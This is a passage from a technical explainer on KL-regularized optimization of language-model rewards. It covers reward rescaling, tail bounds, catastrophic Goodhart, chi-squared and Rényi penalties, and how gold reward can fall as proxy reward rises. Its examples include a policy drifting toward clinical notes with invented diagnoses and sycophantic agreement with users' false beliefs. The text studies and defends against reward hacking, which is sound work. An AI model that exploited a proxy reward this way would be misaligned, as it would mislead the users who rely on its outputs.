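| Pass/fail, base rate p | log(1 − p + pe^λ) | pe^λ/(1 − p + pe^λ) | r log(r/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − p)) | 50% at 1.61 nats for p = 0.01 |
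| Exponential, mean θ | −log(1 − θλ), for λ < 1/θ | θ/(1 − θλ) | r/θ − 1 − log(r/θ) | reward 5θ at 2.39 nats |

The next table gives the gain for each distribution in units of its standard deviation under the reference policy, which puts the curves on one scale.

| KL (nats) | Uniform | Gaussian | Exponential | Pass/fail, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 2.13 |
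| 1 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 2.15 | 3.49 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 3.51 | 5.74 |
| 4 | 1.71 | 2.83 | 5.94 | 9.20 |

At a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, the uniform and Gaussian gains are almost the same, and the other two are higher because their score distributions are positively skewed. By 4 nats, the uniform gain is close to its limit of 1.73 standard deviations, while the exponential gain is more than twice the Gaussian gain.

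Pass/fail scores have the largest gains in the table, even though they have a ceiling. A success that happens once in a hundred tries is nearly ten standard deviations above the mean, so moving probability onto it produces large gains until failures have no probability left. The pass/fail curve reaches its maximum at 4.61 nats, and the exponential curve doesn't overtake it until about 7.6 nats. A ceiling on the score therefore doesn't by itself imply small gains over the range of KL that a developer might use.

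A simple filter explains why the curves differ in shape. Keeping only the top fraction e^(−k) of reference outputs gives a KL divergence of k nats, so each extra nat lets the policy be e times as selective. The gain in reward depends on how quickly scores rise as outputs get rarer. Under exponential scores, the filter's cutoff is exactly θk and the average score above it is θ(k + 1), which is linear in KL. At the same KL, tilting raises the average by a further θ log x. Under Gaussian scores, the cutoff grows roughly as √k, and under uniform scores it approaches the maximum score exponentially fast.

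Between the best output in a thousand and the best in a million, a Gaussian score rises from 3.1 to 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, an exponential score rises from 5.9 to 12.8, and a uniform score hardly rises at all. A pass/fail score with pass probability p = 0.01 doesn't rise, because the best output in a thousand already passes. Choosing one of these formulas therefore requires an assumption about outputs that may be too rare to appear in the sample used to fit it.

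The Gaussian formula can also give an upper bound on the gain for other distributions. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that, once the mean reward is subtracted, any suitable function that lies above K gives an upper bound on the gain at each KL. For uniform scores, the K of a Gaussian with the same variance is such a function, so the gain is at most σ√(2KL).

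### Rescaling the reward

Reward scores rarely have a natural scale. A developer could square a positive score, take its logarithm, or replace it with its rank among reference outputs without changing which of two outputs scores higher. Best-of-n would therefore return the same output from the same n draws. But the tilted policy weights each output by exp(λU), so it depends on the distances between scores as well as their order.

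Multiplying every score by a positive constant or adding a constant to all of them leaves the family of tilted policies unchanged, though the same policy may occur at a different λ. Any other increasing rescaling produces a different family if there are at least three distinct scores. For scores a < b < c, tilting adds λ(b − a) to the log odds of an output with score b against one with score a, and λ(c − b) to the log odds of c against b. The ratio of these shifts is (c − b)/(b − a) at every positive λ. If a rescaling changes that ratio, no positive λ in the new family can reproduce a tilted policy from the old one. Pass/fail scores have only two values, so every increasing rescaling of them is linear and leaves the family unchanged.

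The three notes from earlier, with scores 0, 1 and 2, show how much this can matter. Their ranks (the share of reference outputs that score no higher) are 0.70, 0.95 and 1.00, and their squared scores are 0, 1 and 4. For each version of the scores, the table shows the tilted policy whose KL is 0.25 nats.

| Reward | Two-line summary | Complete note | Complete note, invented diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
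| Ranks | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Original scores | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Squared scores | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

All three rewards put the notes in the same order and the policies are equally far from π0, but the invented diagnosis appears almost twice as often with squared scores as with ranks. Ranking shrinks the gap between the second and third notes because few reference outputs lie between them. Best-of-three gives the three notes probabilities of 0.34, 0.51 and 0.14 whichever reward the developer uses.

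Rescaling can also turn one frontier into another. If R is the rank of an output and the scores are continuous, R is uniform on [0, 1]. Then −log(1 − R) is exponential with mean 1, and applying the inverse of the normal distribution function to R gives a Gaussian score. The saturating, nearly linear and square-root curves can therefore all come from the same ranking of the same outputs. The scale also affects whether a best policy exists, since the uniform version has one for every positive β but the exponential version has one only when β > 1.

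These policies differ in their output distributions as well as their reward units, even at the same KL. At a KL of 1.30 nats, the policy that tilts by rank beats a random reference output 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the Gaussian version of the same ranking and 78% for the exponential version. More of the exponential version's KL comes from making extreme outputs common, and less from avoiding mediocre ones. Tilting by rank gives the highest win rate at a given KL because the win rate is the expected rank, which is the reward that policy maximizes.

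Developers sometimes rescale a reward to obtain a different optimum. If a user will draw k outputs and keep the best, the natural objective is the expected score of that best output. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that the KL-regularized optimum for this objective is an ordinary tilted policy with a rescaled reward. At score r, the rescaled reward rises at the rate kF(r)^(k−1), where F(r) is the probability that the optimal policy scores at most r. Improvements among low scores therefore add little to the objective, because another of the k draws will probably score higher. The rescaling depends on the policy it produces, but one can still compute it from the reference scores by starting at the lowest and working upward.

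### Ranks as a modelling choice

Ranks are a popular choice because they put every prompt on the same scale. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves that an output's rank is the same under every strictly increasing rescaling of the reward, and that ranks are uniform when scores are continuous. It therefore does no harm if a reward model distorts the distances between outputs, as long as it orders them correctly. The partition function Z also becomes a known constant, β(e^(1/β) − 1), which is about 2,203 at β = 0.1. Matrenok and colleagues use this to train on one scored output at a time. For each output, they compute the log probability ratio that the tilted policy should have, then fit the model to it by regression. With raw scores, they would need to estimate Z for every prompt, which could take 10⁴⁰ samples.

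Khalaf and colleagues assume that proxy rewards are uniformly distributed and say that this loses little generality, because a developer can always convert scores to ranks. This is right for best-of-n, where the conversion doesn't change which output is selected, but it changes the optimization problem that the tilted policy solves. A curve computed from ranks may therefore be a poor prediction for a policy trained on the raw scores.

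In practice, scores and ranks can differ substantially. Balashankar and colleagues took a reward model trained on people's preferences between helpful responses, scored 100 reference responses to each of ten prompts, and plotted the scores against their ranks. On most prompts the points were far from the diagonal, and the distance varied between prompts. They call the reward model miscalibrated only in the sense that its scores were not uniformly distributed. Perfectly accurate scores would also stray from the diagonal if their distribution were Gaussian.

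With continuous scores, best-of-n is itself a tilted policy whose reward is the log of the rank. It multiplies the reference probability of an output with rank R by nR^(n−1) = n exp((n − 1) log R), so λ = n − 1. The reward log R follows the reversed exponential distribution mentioned earlier. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − 1 + 1/n.

Near the top rank, log R is close to R − 1, so Matrenok and colleagues can treat tilting by rank as an approximation to best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1. The approximation is rough at β = 0.1, where tilting gives an average rank of 0.900 at a KL of 1.30 nats and best-of-11 gives 0.917 at 1.49. At β = 0.01, the average ranks agree to three decimals, and the KLs are 3.61 and 3.63. Matrenok and colleagues also show that, for a class of increasing rescalings of rank that are finite at the top, the choice of rescaling stops mattering once β is small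 enough. The policy then concentrates on a narrow band of top ranks, where a smooth rescaling is close to a straight line and acts like a change in β. This result doesn't cover the Gaussian and exponential rescalings, which go to infinity at the top rank.

Ranks must be estimated from reference outputs. Balashankar and colleagues used 100 outputs per prompt in training. Their error bound implies that, with 95% probability, every rank estimated from that many outputs is within 0.14 of the true one. At λ = 10, an error of 0.14 changes an output's weight by a factor of about four. Also, every output that scores higher than all 100 reference outputs gets a rank of 1, so the reward cannot distinguish between such outputs, which strong optimization makes common.

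Ranks discard the size of score differences. Suppose the notes for a routine follow-up are all nearly equally good, while those for a complicated admission range from excellent to dangerous. With raw scores and a shared β, the admission accounts for most of the KL divergence. With ranks and continuous scores, both prompts have the same frontier, and each contributes 1.30 nats at β = 0.1. This is an improvement if the differences in spread are mostly artifacts of the reward model. But if they reflect how much is at stake, ranking makes the policy move as far from π0 to choose between nearly identical notes as to avoid a dangerous one. Bradley–Terry scores retain the size of the differences, which measures how strongly people prefer one output to another.

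## What the tails of the reward allow

Computing the frontier exactly requires the whole score distribution, but an assumption about how quickly outputs become rarer as their scores rise is enough to bound it from above.

### The sub-Gaussian bound

Recall that any policy's KL from π0 is at least λE_π(U) − K(λ) for every positive λ, which probabilists call the entropy inequality. Writing μ for the mean score under π0 and rearranging gives

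gain ≤ (KL + K(λ) − λμ)/λ.

Scores are sub-Gaussian with constant σ if K(λ) − λμ is at most σ²λ²/2 for every λ, so that K lies on or below the curve of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. In that case

gain ≤ KL/λ + σ²λ/2.

The left side does not depend on λ, so we can pick the λ that makes the right side smallest. That is λ = √(2KL)/σ, where the two terms are equal, and the result is

gain ≤ σ√(2KL).

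The bound holds for every policy, whether it comes from reinforcement learning, best-of-n or any other method. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* points out that a better algorithm therefore cannot exceed it. The bound rises only if the rewards of the reference policy's outputs have heavier tails.

A policy attains the bound only if it is the tilted policy at that λ and K touches the Gaussian curve there. With Gaussian scores, the tilted policy meets both conditions at every KL. For pass/fail scores with p = 0.01, the smallest σ for which the bound holds is 0.327, more than three times the actual standard deviation of 0.099. The bound is then exact only at a 99% success rate, which corresponds to a KL of 4.50 nats. At a 50% success rate, it allows a gain of 0.59, but the true gain is 0.49. A developer therefore can't safely use a sample standard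 deviation as σ. If the reward stays within an interval, half the interval's width is always a valid σ.

The same paper extends the bound to sub-gamma scores, which may have tails as heavy as an exponential's. The condition is that K(λ) − λμ is at most σ²λ²/(2(1 − cλ)) for λ between 0 and 1/c, and the same minimization gives

gain ≤ σ√(2KL) + c·KL.

Exponential scores with mean θ satisfy this condition with σ = c = θ. At a KL divergence of 2 nats, the bound is 4θ and the exact gain is 3.51θ. The bound's linear term matches the nearly straight frontier that these scores produce.

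If the optimized policy's scores are also sub-Gaussian, with constant σ_π, the gain is also at most σ_π times the square root of 2KL(π0 ‖ π), which takes the KL in the opposite direction. In the pass/fail example, this lowers the ceiling at 50% success from 0.59 to 0.56. The paper connects the tighter ceiling to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize it. But the ceiling applies to the proxy reward, so it doesn't explain why gold reward would fall. A separate result for gold reward under best-of-n assumes that the proxy is within ε of the gold reward on every output. A judge that badly overrates a few rare notes would violate this assumption.

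### When K is infinite

When scores are heavy-tailed, K(λ) is infinite for every positive λ, so the entropy inequality gives no bound and no best policy exists at any β. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and so is the lognormal distribution, even though all its moments are finite.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how much reward a policy can then gain with a small KL divergence. The construction uses a high threshold t and a constant c below t. It gives the outputs that score above t a total probability of c/t, keeps their relative proportions, and scales down the probability of all other outputs to make room. Since these outputs all score above t, they contribute at least c to the expected reward.

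Let p be the reference probability of scoring above t. The KL is

(c/t) log((c/t)/p) + (1 − c/t) log((1 − c/t)/(1 − p)).

For large t, the second term is close to zero and the first is at most c × (−log p)/t. The paper calls a reward heavy-tailed if p eventually exceeds e^(−at) for every positive a. So −log p grows more slowly than t, and the KL goes to zero. With an exponential tail, −log p grows in proportion to t, and the KL does not go to zero.

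For example, suppose every score is at least 1 and a reference output scores above t with probability t⁻³. The reference mean is 1.5. With c = 10:

| Threshold t | Reference probability above t | New probability above t | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 16.4 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

The expected reward stays about eleven times the reference mean while the KL falls almost to zero. A reader of a thousand outputs from the last policy would have about a 1% chance of seeing anything unusual. If the extreme outputs get probability t^(−0.8) instead of 10/t, the expected reward grows without limit as t increases, and the KL still goes to zero. A hard cap on KL, like the KL penalty, therefore doesn't limit the expected reward. The Legendre transform K*(r) is zero for every r above the mean,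 although no policy reaches such an expected reward at exactly zero KL.

### What this implies for gold reward

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues generalizes this construction. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. Theorem 2 covers light tails, where limiting the KL does limit the mean, and the gain goes to zero as the KL does. This also follows from the entropy inequality, because with λ = √KL, both KL/λ and (K(λ) − λμ)/λ go to zero as the KL does.

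Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed result to language models. The reward depends only on the finished text, and each step only adds a token. So one can reweight whole texts as above and then compute the next-token probabilities that produce the reweighted distribution.

If the proxy reward U is heavy-tailed and the gold reward V is light-tailed, then by Theorem 3 some policies have enormous expected U and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. By Theorem 2, applied to V, the expected gold reward of those policies is at most slightly above the reference policy's. The paper's term for this is catastrophic Goodhart. The argument doesn't require the proxy's errors to be independent of V.

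The theorems do not imply that gold reward falls, and it barely changes if V is also light-tailed on its lower side. If V's lower tail is heavy, a policy with tiny KL could also have arbitrarily low expected gold reward, but only under a further assumption about which outputs score highly. The theorems also do not imply that training would find the policies they describe. Many other policies score well, and since the penalized objective has no maximum, the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow, which could allow gold reward to rise.

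They are more pessimistic about a cap on KL. Suppose a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme those exploits are. Once expected proxy reward is large, they argue, lowering the quality of ordinary answers frees KL with less loss of reward than exploiting the proxy less often would. This is a heuristic argument about a toy model, and they present it as likely rather than proved.

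Theory for learning algorithms has a similar gap. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves performance guarantees when the reward model is wrong, but assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

### Real rewards are bounded

A real model has finitely many outputs, so its reward has a maximum and K is finite. Kwa and colleagues accept this, but call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it over its range. Whether the maximum helps depends on how high it is.

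Take the scores from the last table and clip them at 1,000, so that any higher score counts as 1,000. One reference output in a billion is affected. A tilted policy now exists for every β:

| β | Share scoring above 500 | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003% | 1.54 | 0.0003 |
| 60 | 2% | 21.7 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 36% | 356 | 6.65 |
| 40 | 99% | 982 | 20.1 |
| 1 | nearly 100% | 1,000 | 20.7 |

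The policy is almost the reference policy at β = 100, but at β = 40 nearly all its outputs are ones the reference policy would almost never produce. Because the scores have a standard deviation of only 0.87, a developer might reasonably try values of β between 0.01 and 1, all of which would give the result in the last row of the table. Clipping at a million instead moves this change in behavior to a β of about 24,000.

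The row for β = 60 resembles the unbounded construction. The policy usually behaves like π0, and most of its expected reward comes from 2% of its outputs. With Gaussian scores of the same standard deviation, the gain at that KL would be 0.69, compared with 20.2 here. The sub-Gaussian bound applies to the clipped scores, but the smallest valid σ is about 155, so the bound on the gain is over 120.

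A low clip works much better. Clipping at 5 affects 0.8% of reference outputs and makes σ = 2 valid, which limits the gain at 0.32 nats to 1.6. But the reward then no longer distinguishes good outputs from excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. Clipping its rewards would remove its incentive to increase its largest gains or reduce its largest losses.

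Developers have to clip each output's reward. If they instead maximize a bounded function of the *expected* reward, minus the KL, the problem gets worse. When the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can approach the function's upper limit with almost no KL, so every nearly optimal policy has a KL near zero and, if V is light-tailed, almost no gain in gold reward.

### Measured tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

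Sampling rarely produces extreme rewards, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The highest-scoring one was so improbable under Llama that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. This would raise expected reward by only about 0.02. Keeping only the best of every 1.7 million or so ordinary outputs would require the same KL divergence.

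This is decent evidence against very heavy tails in those two models, but random tokens do not come from a realistic reference policy, and 16,000 samples provide little information about outputs rarer than one in 16,000. The search also covered only a tiny part of the space. Finally, a light-tailed proxy reward suggests, but does not guarantee, that its errors are light-tailed.

More recent measurements mostly agree. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) models each prompt's scores as a mixture of two normal distributions, which is light-tailed. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined 5,000 scores from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of the scores was often skewed, but the upper tail was close to a truncated Gaussian. These are small samples of prompts. Light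 tails also do not make the top scores trustworthy. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), correct answers to mathematics problems had higher average scores than incorrect ones, but judging by the means and variances, incorrect answers may receive most of the highest scores.

Estimating a tail's shape is also error-prone. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied a toxicity classifier rather than a reward model, using four language models and 30,000 prompts for each. The usual summary of a tail's shape is the tail index, which is positive for power laws, zero for exponential-like tails and negative for tails with a hard limit. On the classifier's probability scale, the estimates were between 0.9 and 1.2, which would suggest a very heavy tail even though a probability cannot exceed 1. After converting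 the probabilities to log odds, Zhou got estimates between −0.18 and 0. An earlier pilot with 2,000 prompts found a difference of 0.28 between two conditions, but the difference was only 0.009 in the full sample. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.10 takes at least 31,400 prompts per condition when only the top 5% of scores count as the tail.

Even a perfect estimate of the tail index might not be enough to determine whether K is finite. The lognormal distribution has a tail index of zero, like the normal and the exponential, but its K is infinite for every positive λ.

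Some papers use "heavy-tailed" in another sense. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, estimate a tail parameter for each prompt, and call the tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum. K is finite for all rewards bounded in this way.

### Replacing the KL penalty

KL lets rare outputs become vastly more common at little cost because it takes the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence squares the ratio instead:

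χ² = the mean, under π0, of (π/π0 − 1)².

In the three policies built from the power-law tail, χ² *rises* from about 10⁴ to 10⁸ while the KL vanishes. The gain in any reward is the covariance, under π0, between that reward and the ratio π/π0. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

gain ≤ σ√χ²,

where σ is now the ordinary standard deviation. This bound requires only a finite variance.

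The form of the best policy changes too. Maximizing expected reward minus (β/2)χ² gives

π(y)/π0(y) = 1 + (U(y) − μ)/β,

provided this is never negative. The weight on an output is linear in its score, where the KL solution is exponential. For the unclipped power-law scores, β = 0.5 gives an expected reward of 3.0, and outputs above 1,000 appear about three times in a million. With a smaller β, the formula would make some probabilities negative. The solution then gives outputs below a threshold s zero probability and weights the rest in proportion to U − s. Under a KL penalty, by contrast, every output that π0 can produce keeps some probability.

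Rényi divergences generalize this. The divergence of order α is the log of the mean of (π/π0)^(α−1) under π, divided by α − 1. It approaches KL as α approaches 1, and at α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive the best policy under a cap on this divergence:

| Divergence | Weight on an output with score u | What must be finite under π0 |
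|---|---|---|
| KL | exp(u/β) | mean of exp(U/β) |
| Chi-squared | u − s, or 0 below s | variance of U |
| Rényi, order α > 1 | (u − s)^(1/(α−1)), or 0 below s | mean of \|U\|^(α/(α−1)) |

As α grows, the exponent falls towards zero and the policy approaches a filter that keeps the top-scoring outputs in their original proportions. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a cap on Rényi divergence keeps expected reward finite for heavy tails that decay like exp(−u^θ), with θ below 1. Their bound contains a constant that remains when the divergence is zero, so it rules out unbounded expected reward but gives little information about small changes. The bound applies only to the proxy reward.

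### Rényi penalties in training

The same paper tests these penalties in reinforcement learning. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the proxy was a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model, and the gold reward was a stronger reward model not used in training. Training ran for up to 1,500 steps with β = 1 and penalty orders from 1 (KL) to 10. The original proxy scores looked light-tailed, so the authors made the tails heavier by raising each score's magnitude to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign.

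Under KL with the transformed scores, gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from π0, while proxy reward generally kept rising. With orders 2 to 10, gold reward typically rose and levelled off. A second experiment trained a policy to exploit a reward model with raw token sequences, which can score highly even when they are nonsense, and used another reward model as the gold standard. The gold reward rose and then fell under KL, and approached a plateau at orders 2 and 4.

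The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence, because every run used a β of 1. Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so the same β gives a stronger penalty than it does with KL. A KL run with a larger β might have levelled off too. The power transformation also changes the scale of the reward, turning a score of 3 into 6,561 at the eighth power. That could greatly weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward even if tail shape had no effect, although the training algorithm compares completions of the same prompt and may undo some of the rescaling. In another test, with heavy-tailed noise added to the reward, gold reward was stable at orders 2 to 10, but there was no KL run for comparison.

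### The case for chi-squared

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, favour chi-squared over KL because it limits the effect of reward-model error, which matters even when rewards are bounded. Developers fit a reward model to outputs from π0, so its error on those outputs is small on average. By the same covariance argument, the average absolute error under a new policy is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error under π0, whereas KL gives no comparable guarantee.

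The method combines both penalties, which keeps every output's probability above zero. For rewards between 0 and R, no output becomes more than roughly 1 + R/β times as likely, whereas under KL alone the factor can approach exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

A summarization experiment compared the chi-squared method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses only KL. After four passes through the data at β = 0.005, the chi-squared method's win rate was 51.6% and DPO's was 0.5%. At each method's best setting, the rates were 56.5% and 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that chi-squared regularization makes results less sensitive to the settings than that it raises the best achievable quality.

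Chi-squared also connects gold reward to the correlation ρ between proxy and gold reward under π0, which developers can estimate. As long as the linear solution applies to every output, the gain in V is exactly ρ√χ² standard deviations of V, whatever the shape of the tails. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves a lower bound on the true improvement for multi-step environments. In the restatement by *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the penalty's strength is σ√(1 − ρ²), so a proxy that correlates less with the true reward needs a stronger penalty. In the 2024 paper's experiments, chi-squared often achieved higher true reward than KL and was less sensitive to the penalty's strength.

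A more cautious penalty does worse when high scores are accurate, because it moves less probability to the best outputs. Hsu and colleagues therefore interpolate between the KL and chi-squared solutions for each prompt.

No choice of divergence corrects a reward that ranks outputs wrongly. For the three clinical notes, a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.5 gives an expected proxy reward of 1.0, and 21.5% of sampled notes contain an invented diagnosis. That share is 30% under the KL solution with the same expected reward and 5% under the reference policy.

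## How gold reward changes when the proxy is optimized

To calculate how the extra invented diagnoses change the gold reward, we also need the conditional gold mean m(u), which is the average gold reward of the reference policy's outputs with proxy reward u.

### The gold curve

Because tilting treats outputs with the same proxy score alike, the mix of good and bad outputs at each score stays as it was under π0. Expected gold reward under the tilted policy is therefore

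G(λ) = E_λ(V) = E_λ(m(U)),

the mean of m over the tilted distribution of proxy scores. In terms of π0, it is the mean of V exp(λU) divided by Z(λ). Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

G′(λ) = E_λ(UV) − E_λ(U) E_λ(V) = Cov_λ(U, V),

the covariance of proxy and gold reward under the tilted policy. If the proxy is perfect, this is the variance K″(λ). Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, and then gold reward falls as proxy reward rises. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the same formula for any bounded measure of behavior, such as how often a model agrees with a user's false belief.

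Gold reward can peak at some λ only if its covariance with the proxy is zero there. The proxy may still vary a great deal between outputs at that point, but gold reward no longer has a linear trend with proxy score.

A small increase in λ raises KL at the rate λK″(λ), so the gold reward gained per nat is

Cov_λ(U, V) / (λK″(λ)).

The covariance divided by the variance K″(λ) is the slope of the best straight line for predicting gold reward from proxy reward under the tilted policy. Each extra nat of KL divergence therefore adds β to the proxy reward and β times that slope to the gold reward.

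Suppose the physician gives the three clinical notes gold rewards of 0 for the two-line summary, 1 for the complete note, and −1 for the note with the invented diagnosis. The proxy scores are still 0, 1 and 2.

| λ | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Covariance | Gold per nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.200 | 0.080 | infinite |
| 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.44 | 0.216 | 0.046 | 0.47 |
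| 0.47 | 0.045 | 0.53 | 0.2215 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.177 | −0.178 | −0.31 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.38 | −0.167 | −0.453 | −0.45 |

Gold reward rises at first because tilting replaces summaries with complete notes faster than it adds invented diagnoses. It peaks at λ ≈ 0.47, where the KL divergence is still below 0.05 nats, and returns to its starting value at λ = 0.85. The proxy reward rises smoothly throughout, with no kink or plateau at either point. As λ grows further, gold reward approaches −1, the gold reward of the note with the highest proxy reward.

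*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) derives closed forms for gold reward and KL as functions of λ when there are finitely many responses. It treats the policy at the limit of strong optimization as a good indicator of whether overoptimization occurs. The indicator works in this example because gold reward tends to −1, far below its starting value. But it can miss a fall in gold reward that later reverses, as a case below shows.

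A smaller λ limits the damage but cannot correct the proxy. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) applies the covariance formula to the probability of outputs on which the proxy is unreliable. Reducing λ makes that probability grow more slowly, but it is not guaranteed to stop growing unless the developer has some information about which outputs those are.

### The first terms of the curve

Near λ = 0 a few joint cumulants describe the gold curve, in the same way that ordinary cumulants describe the proxy curve. Take the log of the mean of exp(λU + sV) under π0, differentiate it once with respect to s, and set s to zero. The result is G(λ), and its expansion in λ is

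G(λ) = ν + Cov(U, V) λ + κ(U, U, V) λ²/2 + …

where ν is the mean gold reward, all the quantities refer to the reference policy, and

κ(U, U, V) = the mean of (U − μ)²(V − ν).

The initial slope is the covariance of proxy and gold reward. Replacing λ by √(2KL)/σ turns the first term into

gold gain ≈ ρσ_V √(2KL),

where ρ is the correlation between U and V, and σ_V is the standard deviation of V. Tilting by the gold reward itself would gain σ_V√(2KL). Near the reference policy, then, optimizing the proxy captures a fraction ρ of the gold reward available at the same KL. For the three notes ρ is 0.27.

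The next term measures whether outputs with proxy scores far from the mean, in either direction, have unusually high or low gold reward. Because the distance is squared, errors at low proxy scores count as much as errors at high ones, although optimization moves away from low scores.

Suppose the proxy scores are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, and gold reward equals the proxy score except for the top outputs, whose gold reward is −1. The expansion of the gold gain then begins 0.50λ − 0.24λ². A perfect proxy would give an initial slope of 0.80, so part of the problem already shows in the slope. If the gold reward of the worst outputs is also three points below their proxy score, at −5, the expansion begins 0.80λ − 0.48λ². The two errors cancel in the covariance, so the initial slope is the same as with a perfect proxy, but they add in the second term,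 which is twice as large as with the top error alone.

If the proxy instead scores the top outputs too high and the bottom outputs too low, the two errors cancel in the λ² term but still affect the initial slope and the λ³ term.

For the three notes, κ(U, U, V) is −0.096. The expansion up to that term puts the peak at λ = 0.83, well past the true one. Adding the λ³ term, whose coefficient is −0.048, moves the estimate to 0.48. The expansion can be this accurate because the peak is so close to the reference policy. A peak several nats away depends on higher cumulants, which are dominated by rare outputs and hard to estimate from a sample.

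With many prompts and a shared λ, the initial slope is the average of the within-prompt covariances. Pooling outputs across prompts before computing the covariance is misleading, as it was for the proxy curve, because differences between prompts raise the pooled correlation but no policy can exploit them.

### What correlation on reference outputs misses

The correlation on reference outputs determines only one part of the gold curve, the covariance at λ = 0. The rest depends on covariances under policies that produce other outputs. Suppose half the reference outputs have a proxy reward of 0, half have a proxy reward of 1, and gold reward equals proxy reward, except that one output in a million has a proxy reward of 5 and a gold reward of −5. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.9998. In a sample of 10,000 outputs, the sample correlation has a 99% chance of being exactly 1.

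| λ | KL (nats) | Gold reward | Gold reward without the rare output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 3.11 | −0.46 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 12.9 | −4.68 | 0.98 |

Up to λ = 1, the sample predicts gold reward almost perfectly. Between λ = 2 and λ = 3, the rare output rises from 0.5% of the policy's outputs to nearly 25%.

Average error is an even weaker guide. In a simplified model that Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze, good outputs score 0 on both rewards, while bad outputs have a gold reward of −1 and a positive proxy reward. If 1% of reference outputs are bad and their proxy reward is 1, the proxy's mean squared error is only 0.04. Its correlation with gold reward is −1, because each reward takes only two values and the proxy puts them in the opposite order. Average gold reward falls as soon as λ rises above 0, but slowly at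 first. It is still only −0.03 at λ = 1, then reaches −0.60 at λ = 5.

Rare outputs can also reverse a drift that began badly. Shapira and colleagues write the total change in a behavior as its covariance, under π0, with exp(λU), divided by Z(λ). When each output either has the behavior or lacks it, this becomes

change in frequency = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀)/Z(λ),

where p is the reference frequency, M₁ is the mean of exp(λU) among outputs with the behavior, and M₀ is the same mean among the others. For small λ, the sign depends on which group has the higher average reward. For large λ, it depends on which group has the highest-scoring outputs.

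Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which the two comparisons disagree. With one choice of numbers, half of all responses agree with the user's false belief and score 1. Of the responses that correct the user, 95% score 0 and 5% score 5, for an average of 0.25. The frequency of agreement rises from 50% to 53% at λ = 0.3, returns to 50% at λ = 0.55, and falls to 25% at λ = 1. If the gold objective is to correct the user, gold reward first falls and then rises.

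In one set of experiments, a model generated 128 responses to each prompt. It was instructed to agree with the user in half of them and to be accurate in the other half, and open reward models scored the responses. Whether the agreeing responses had the higher average score predicted whether sycophancy rose or fell under best-of-n, and also between versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning. The two instructions may also have produced different writing styles, so part of the measured gap could reflect style rather than agreement.

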